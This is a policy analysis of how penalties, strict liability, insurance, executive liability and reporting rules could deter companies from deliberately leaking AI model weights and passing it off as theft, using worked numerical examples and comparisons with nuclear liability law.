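- B is what the holder gains from having the weights public.
- D is the penalty for a leak that the enforcer proves was deliberate.
- q is the chance of proving it.
- L is the penalty for any other leak, including a theft or an accident.

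A staged leak pays on average when

B > qD + (1 − q)L

As an invented example, suppose the holder of a model's weights gets a benefit (B) of $500 million from releasing them deliberately. The penalty is $2 billion (D) if the release is proved deliberate, which has a probability of 0.1 (q), and $10 million (L) if it is treated as a leak. The expected penalty is 0.1 × $2,000 million + 0.9 × $10 million, or $209 million, so the holder's average net gain is $291 million. To remove that gain, L would have to be ($500 million − $200 million) ÷ 0.9, or about $333 million. The L required falls quickly as proof becomes more likely.

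| Chance of proving intent (q) | L needed to deter the leak |
|---|---|
| 0% | $500 million |
| 5% | $421 million |
| 10% | $333 million |
| 15% | $235 million |
| 20% | $125 million |
| 25% | None |

An enforcer that raised q from 10% to 25%, perhaps with better logs and rewards for whistleblowers, could therefore leave L at $10 million. Holders whose weights really were stolen would fare much better than if the enforcer raised L.

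Even an L of $333 million doesn't remove the whole advantage of denial. Publishing openly would cost this holder $2 billion, while staging a leak would cost it $500 million on average. The two would cost the same only if L equaled D. But the enforcer doesn't need to set L that high, because a holder has no reason to stage a leak that gains it nothing. The model also leaves out the damage to the holder's reputation, which would lower the L needed.

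American state penalties are far below $333 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* does not list the escape of weights as such among the violations. The state's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, which is a thousand times the maximum penalty per violation.

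New York's maximum penalties are now a tenth of what legislators first set. The original maximum was $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximums are now $1 million and $3 million, the same as those Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives for Illinois.

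Europe's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $333 million for a company that turns over about $11 billion, but the European Commission would have to show negligence or intent. The proposed federal fine of $1 million a day for late reporting would take 333 days to reach that sum, and a holder that had staged a leak could avoid the fine by promptly reporting the leak as a theft.

### Negligence and strict liability

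Under a negligence rule, a holder pays L only if it failed to take the care the law expects. Suppose a developer buys excellent security, passes its audits and then has a trusted engineer carry the weights out. Unless the enforcer proves intent, the developer pays nothing, because nobody can show it was careless. The expected penalty falls to $200 million, as if L didn't exist, and D would have to rise to $5 billion to deter the leak.

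Strict liability removes this escape because the holder must pay L, set here at $333 million, even if nobody proves intent or carelessness. A company robbed by a foreign intelligence service therefore owes the same amount as a company that staged a leak without being caught. The table uses this value of L and the invented figures above.

| Rule | Average cost of staging a leak | What an honest theft victim pays |
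|---|---|---|
| Penalty for proven intent only | $200 million | Nothing |
| Negligence, if the holder met the standard | $200 million | Nothing |
| Negligence, if the holder clearly fell short | $500 million | $333 million |
| Strict liability | $500 million | $333 million |
| Strict liability, half price for audited good security | $350 million | $167 million |

If good security halves a holder's liability, a holder that leaked the weights deliberately can buy good security and qualify too. Deterrence depends on the lowest L for which a guilty holder can qualify, so a legislature that offered the discount would have to double the full liability to keep the same deterrent effect.

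A negligence rule could still help indirectly. If the expected standard of care includes tamper-evident logs and two-person approval for every export, a staged leak needs more participants and leaves more evidence. Good security also makes a claim of theft harder to believe. If these effects raised q to 25%, the negligence rule would deter the leak in the example without making careful theft victims pay anything. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* similarly states that safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks.

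Strict liability is seriously unfair to victims of theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, so even a laboratory with exemplary security could owe the full penalty. If strict liability deterred every staged leak, only laboratories that had not staged one would pay L.

Supporters of strict liability can reply that a company that profits from holding something dangerous should pay when it escapes. At the 2% yearly chance of accidental loss used earlier, a $333 million penalty would cost an honest holder an average of $6.7 million a year. A leading laboratory could treat that as an ordinary business expense and reduce it by improving its security.

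*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that courts in the mid-twentieth century made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products because injured people struggled to prove negligence, and that the complexity of AI creates a similar difficulty. But it also notes that courts later drifted back towards negligence for defects in design and warnings, and that tort law has mostly not imposed strict liability for physical harm. Strict liability for leaks would probably have to come from a legislature. It would be easiest to justify for the few models whose escape could do enormous damage.

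### Holders that cannot pay

A holder can't pay a penalty larger than what it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the liability as only $30,000, and so may take too many risks and too little care. Economists call such a person judgment-proof.

Suppose the holder in the model has only $250 million. It would lose that amount whether or not the enforcer proves intent, instead of $2 billion with proof or $333 million without it. Since it values publication at $500 million, neither penalty deters it. It doesn't need deniability, because it would lose no more than $250 million by publishing openly.

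This assumes that the enforcer can't seize the gain. If the $500 million arrived as cash before the judgment, the holder would have $750 million to lose, and open publication would no longer be profitable. A staged leak would still cost only $375 million on average, and L would have to rise to about $472 million to deter it. But the gain from a leak may well go to a sister company or a foreign sponsor, or it may be wider use of the model, which nobody can seize.

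Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish liability that is reduced proportionally from liability that is capped. A low chance of proof reduces the expected penalty proportionally, so a larger D can make up for it. Limited assets cap the penalty, and no increase in D or L can raise it above that cap.

How many AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the liability. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive it, start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising money from investors. His figures quickly became outdated. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but Fortune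 reported in November 2026 that the company had taken in $17 billion in a single quarter.

The leading laboratories could pay a penalty of $333 million, so the problem lies mostly with smaller holders, such as universities, start-ups and customers with a copy of the weights. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the same problem among young companies selling AI legal advice, whose potential liabilities far exceed their assets. A rich developer could also limit what it would have to pay by putting the weights in a subsidiary that owns little else. Courts or legislatures could counter that by making the parent company liable, one of the remedies Shavell lists.

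Limited assets also affect how carefully a holder guards its weights. Suppose ordinary security leaves a 5% yearly chance of a leak, and better security costs an extra $8 million and cuts the chance to 1%. A wealthy holder facing strict liability of $333 million will buy the better security, because that lowers its total expected cost from $16.7 million to $11.3 million. A holder with only $180 million in assets will keep ordinary security, because its expected liability is $9 million, whereas the better security and the remaining risk would cost it $9.8 million. If a negligence rule required the better security, this holder would comply, because it would pay $8 million and avoid liability.

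Shavell reached the same general result, that a holder with limited assets may take more care under negligence than under strict liability, but he assumed that taking care did not use up money that could pay damages. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite when care costs money, as most computer security does. So it is unclear which rule would make poorer holders more careful.

A legislature could also require anyone who holds dangerous weights to have a minimum level of assets. In the example, the minimum would have to be at least $500 million, the value of B, which would exclude nearly every university. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that the best minimum is lower than the full harm, because a strict requirement excludes some people whose activity is worth more than the risk it creates.

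### Compulsory insurance

Insurance lets a holder with few assets pay a large penalty, and a good insurer charges more for bad security. Without insurance, a holder with $50 million in assets that cut its yearly chance of a leak from 5% to 1% would save $2 million a year in expected liability. With full cover for a $333 million penalty and a premium that reflected the risk, it would save $13.3 million a year in premiums. Shavell's 2005 analysis supports compulsory insurance under these conditions, but only if the insurer can observe how careful the holder is. Otherwise insurance makes policyholders less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents.

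An insurer can inspect encryption, access controls and logs, but it can't easily tell whether a chief executive has told an engineer to leak the weights. Compulsory insurance should therefore help with careless losses, but it could make staged leaks more attractive. Suppose a policy covers 90% of L and, like most liability insurance, excludes deliberate acts. If a wealthy holder staged a leak and no one could prove it, the holder would pay only $33 million. Its average cost would fall from $500 million to $230 million, which would make staging a leak profitable again.

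The insurer would have its own reason to look for fraud, however. It would lose $300 million on each leak it paid for, so it could afford good investigators, and a policy could require the holder to give them access to its logs and staff. If they raised the chance of proving intent from 10% to about 24%, the leak would no longer be profitable. Insurance would not deter the holder with $250 million, because that holder would still have only $250 million to lose. Its main benefit in that case would be to ensure that somebody paid the penalty. The law should therefore make the insurer pay first and then try to recover the money if the leak turned out to be deliberate.

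*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) made an early proposal that developers who officially release weights be required to buy insurance, with a premium that rises with the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A legislature could apply the same pricing to anyone who holds a secret copy. A customer that gained $10 million a year from its copy would give it up if the annual premium were $20 million, leaving fewer copies to leak.

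Insurers may not want to offer this cover. Trout reports from conversations with them that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Cover for $333 million would then cost $20 million to $33 million a year, several times the $6.7 million average loss in the earlier example. He expects that ordinary insurers would not offer cover much beyond $500 million. He adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts. If an insurer kept that exclusion, a holder that falsely blamed a foreign government for a theft might lose its cover, which would help deter such lies. An honest victim of state hackers would also lose its cover.

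Trout's preferred scheme would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion in insurance against named catastrophes. The government would threaten to make insurance companies form a joint pool if the industry didn't set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The scheme would bar developers from using pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. That rule matters particularly for staged leaks, since a captive has no incentive to expose its parent's fraud. Trout has a commercial interest in such schemes because he works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

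A mutual insurer would give rival laboratories a financial interest in one another's honesty. The American nuclear industry offers an encouraging example. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the industry's self-regulatory body helped get a utility's chief executive removed by showing its unheeded warnings to the board and the regulator. But power companies seldom compete as fiercely as AI laboratories do, and few laboratories would want competitors to inspect the systems that protect their weights.

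Trout also argues for combining insurance with strict liability. Under negligence, courts often judge care by what is normal in the industry. A single insurer covering every developer could therefore save money by discouraging them all from adopting a higher standard. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for leaks whatever the industry normally did, so it would have more reason to support better security.

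### Personal liability for managers

The managers of a judgment-proof company may have more to lose than the company does. Shavell suggests criminal penalties, especially prison, for people who would take excessive risks if only their assets were at stake. Buell (2017) argues in *Criminally Bad Management* that civil liability and pay arrangements have limited effects on managers' behavior, which is partly why people look to criminal law.

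A prison sentence requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the chance of imposing one may be lower than the 10% in the example. The threat of prison could still deter many executives, because a 5% chance of several years in prison may worry a manager who would accept a 5% chance of a corporate fine. Fines on the company also remain useful. In *Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) regard corporate liability as vital to deterring individuals, partly because it expresses social condemnation. They also stress that governments must reliably detect the misconduct. Personal liability does not solve the problem of a low q.

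A legislature could remove the need to prove intent by applying something like L to managers. For example, senior executives might have to return two years of bonuses after any leak of a covered model. They would need to know about the rule in advance, and the law would have to bar the company from reimbursing them. Making executives return bonuses after a theft they could not have prevented would be harsh but tolerable, while imprisoning them for it would be intolerable.

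This approach would work best against a manager who wanted the leak for the company's sake, and would do little against a founder who took no bonus and wanted the model public on principle. It would also give executives a personal reason to hide a theft.

### Concealed thefts and reporting discounts

Suppose a thief has copied the weights but not yet published them, and there is a 40% chance that the authorities will find out without the company's help. Reporting the theft costs the company $333 million, while keeping quiet costs it 40% of that on average, or $133 million. The strict penalty therefore makes silence cheaper for the company when a warning would be most useful.

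Arlen made this objection to corporate liability in general in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). If a company is strictly liable for its employees' crimes, investigating and reporting them can increase its own chance of punishment. She proposes holding the company liable in every case but penalizing it much less if it monitors its staff, reports crimes and cooperates with investigators.

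The reduction in penalty has to be large. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) found that the American guidelines for sentencing companies reduced penalties too little, especially for large firms whose managers were involved in the crime. It cites evidence that crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines took effect as before.

A simple discount for reporting leaks would create a new problem, because a holder that had staged a leak could report an invented theft and claim the discount too. The reduced penalty would have to be below $133 million to make reporting worthwhile. With a penalty that low, the holder's average cost would be about $320 million, well below its gain of $500 million.

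A legislature could instead keep the penalty at $333 million for companies that report a leak and raise it above $833 million for those that don't. With a 40% chance of discovery, not reporting would then cost a company more than $333 million on average. Companies would have a reason to report but would gain nothing by inventing a theft, although a small company could not pay the higher penalty.

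The other solution is to give the discount only for cooperation that makes a false report risky, and not for the report alone. If access to original logs and private interviews with staff raised the chance of proving intent from 10% to 20%, a penalty of $130 million would be enough. An honest company would save slightly by reporting, because it would face $130 million instead of $133 million. A dishonest one would expect to pay $504 million, slightly more than its gain. Both margins are thin, but each further increase in the chance of proving intent would widen them.

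Arlen's remedy works only if the company has some interest in catching its employees, and she focuses on large firms whose owners don't run them day to day. If the founders control a laboratory and ordered the leak themselves, they won't report it, however much reporting would reduce the penalty. The enforcer would have to rely on somebody else who took part to report it.

A large penalty also helps blackmailers. A thief with a company's weights could threaten to publish them, and a company facing a $333 million penalty might pay almost that much to prevent it. Paying would not guarantee that the thief deleted the copy. The law could ban such payments and give the reporting discount to companies that refuse to make them, but removing the danger completely would be hard.

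### Outside evaluators and other recipients

Developers sometimes give outsiders access to a model to test it for dangers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* warns that weights can leak even when only a select group, such as institutional researchers, has access. If an evaluator with a copy had a 0.5% chance of losing it, strict liability would add about $1.7 million to the expected cost of the evaluation. A developer might then refuse access, and one that disliked scrutiny could use the liability as a credible excuse.

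Evaluators can do much of their testing on the developer's own servers or in a secure government facility, without taking a copy of the weights away. This is reasonable for most tests, though the developer could watch them. Exempting evaluators' copies from liability would be dangerous because a developer could then choose a careless evaluator and expect the weights to leak. If the law reduced the penalty for leaks from approved evaluators, a government body should approve the evaluators and choose which of them receives the copy.

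A penalty for leaks would also make a developer less willing to supply its strongest model to customers who need to run it on their own machines. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) explains that lawyers and security testers need local models when they handle privileged material or data that must not leave the building. They could still use weaker open-weight models, to which the penalty would not apply.

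### The difficulty of proving harm

A court can make a developer pay for damage done with a leaked model only if someone connects the damage to that model. A criminal can run the weights on a private computer, leaving no record with the developer, and may never admit which model helped. Suppose a leak contributes to $2 billion of damage but victims can prove the connection for only 5% of it. The developer then pays $100 million, and the average cost of a staged leak is only $290 million.

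The developer would also argue that the criminal's decision broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers this defence in cases where a user removes a model's safeguards. It proposes that the developer should have to prove who the user was and that the user removed the safeguards, and that the defence should apply only to sophisticated attacks. These limits are sensible for a model running on the developer's servers, but they fit leaked weights less well, since it may be impossible to identify the user and removing the safeguards may take little skill.

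Mishcon de Reya knows of no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it releases a strong open-weight model that later enables a large attack. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of how a person and a model interacted is unavailable. It also cites the legal scholar David Vladeck's argument that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate responsibility for advanced AI. LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* lists a bill, A08833, that would make developers of covered models strictly liable for certain injuries. Under such a law, a victim would still have to show that the particular model contributed to the injury.

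The enforcer can avoid this difficulty by charging a fixed penalty for the escape itself. It would then have to show only that the weights were genuine and that the holder was responsible for that copy. The amount could depend on how dangerous the model appeared in tests before the leak. The penalty would sometimes be too high or too low for the damage that followed, and it would compensate victims only if the law put the money into a fund for them. But it would deter staged leaks much more reliably than damages would.

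### Holders that want publication more than money

Some people would leak a model whatever the penalty. An engineer who believed that everyone had a right to the weights might care far more about publishing them than about any fine, and would probably have few assets to pay it with. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that liability gives commercial actors incentives but doesn't address non-commercial misuse. To stop such leakers, it makes more sense to limit who can copy the files. Strict liability helps indirectly by giving their employer a reason to do this.

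The law can also make a leak less valuable to a holder by offering a lawful way to publish. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that laboratories seeking antitrust protection to cooperate on security commit to regular open-weight releases once the models pass independent risk evaluations. This would make leaking less tempting, although the proposal does not concern leaks. If a holder expected to publish lawfully in a year, leaking the model now might be worth only $200 million instead of $500 million. The original $10 million penalty would then be enough to deter the leak, since the leak's expected cost was $209 million. A lawful route to publication wouldn't help with a model that failed its evaluation.

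Courts can do little about a state-backed laboratory abroad. If a laboratory has $50 billion at home and $100 million in the enforcer's country, a court there could in practice collect only the $100 million, and the laboratory's government could reimburse it for whatever it lost. The enforcer could also hurt the laboratory without a court judgment, by excluding it from the enforcer's home market or restricting its access to chips, but a government that wanted the model in use worldwide might accept that damage.

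### Whether the developer or the recipient should pay

Suppose a developer gives a fingerprinted copy of the weights to a customer with $20 million in assets, and a copy with that fingerprint appears online. If the law makes only the customer liable, the enforcer can collect at most $20 million. A developer that had secretly encouraged the leak would pay nothing unless the enforcer proved its involvement. Such a developer might prefer customers with little money and poor security.

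If only the developer is liable, it has good reason to choose its customers carefully and hand out fewer copies. In the earlier illustration, giving LLaMA to 1,000 recipients carried a 63% chance of a leak. If L were $333 million, Meta's expected bill would have been about $210 million, and it would almost certainly have kept the weights on its own servers. But a customer that owed nothing would have less reason to guard its copy, and one that disliked the developer could leak the weights to harm it.

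The best arrangement is probably to make the developer pay first and then let it recover money from a careless recipient. This slightly weakens deterrence, because a developer that had staged the leak could recover the customer's $20 million. L would have to rise from $333 million to about $353 million to make up for this. But making the developer pay first would reduce its incentive to forge a customer's fingerprint, because blaming the customer would no longer cancel most of what it owes.

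Nuclear law takes a simpler approach by channelling liability to the operator of a plant, so victims claim against the operator even if a supplier was at fault. They don't have to prove the operator was careless, and the operator must carry insurance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, and notes that the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the international Paris Convention system requires at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million of national cover and €300 million backed jointly by several states.

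In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes a similar rule for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have" caused them. A leak of very dangerous weights might qualify before anyone was hurt, which would avoid having to trace harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over which AI incidents insurance should cover, so the law would need to state whether a compressed copy such as miqu counts as a leak.

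The comparison with nuclear power does not clearly support making the developer pay for harm caused by a customer's copy. A customer running its own copy of a model resembles the operator who controls a nuclear plant, while the developer resembles the reactor's designer, which is a supplier. Trout chooses the developer largely because it can prevent harm most cheaply, which is a better reason than the analogy. For leaks, the developer also decides who gets a copy.

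Nuclear plant operators don't benefit from meltdowns, so nuclear law mostly deals with accidents. Capped and insured liability suits accidents, but a holder that wants its weights public could exploit both the cap and the insurance. A law on leaks would need to leave the penalty for proven intent uncapped and uninsured, and to keep the cap on L above the amount needed for deterrence, which is $333 million in the example.

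The Paris Convention has another rule worth copying. When one operator sends nuclear material to another, a written contract can determine when liability passes to the recipient. A law on weights could similarly let a recipient take over the developer's liability, but only if the recipient had enough insurance or assets to pay L in full. A large cloud company could then take on liability for its own copy, but a developer could not shift liability to a customer with only $20 million.
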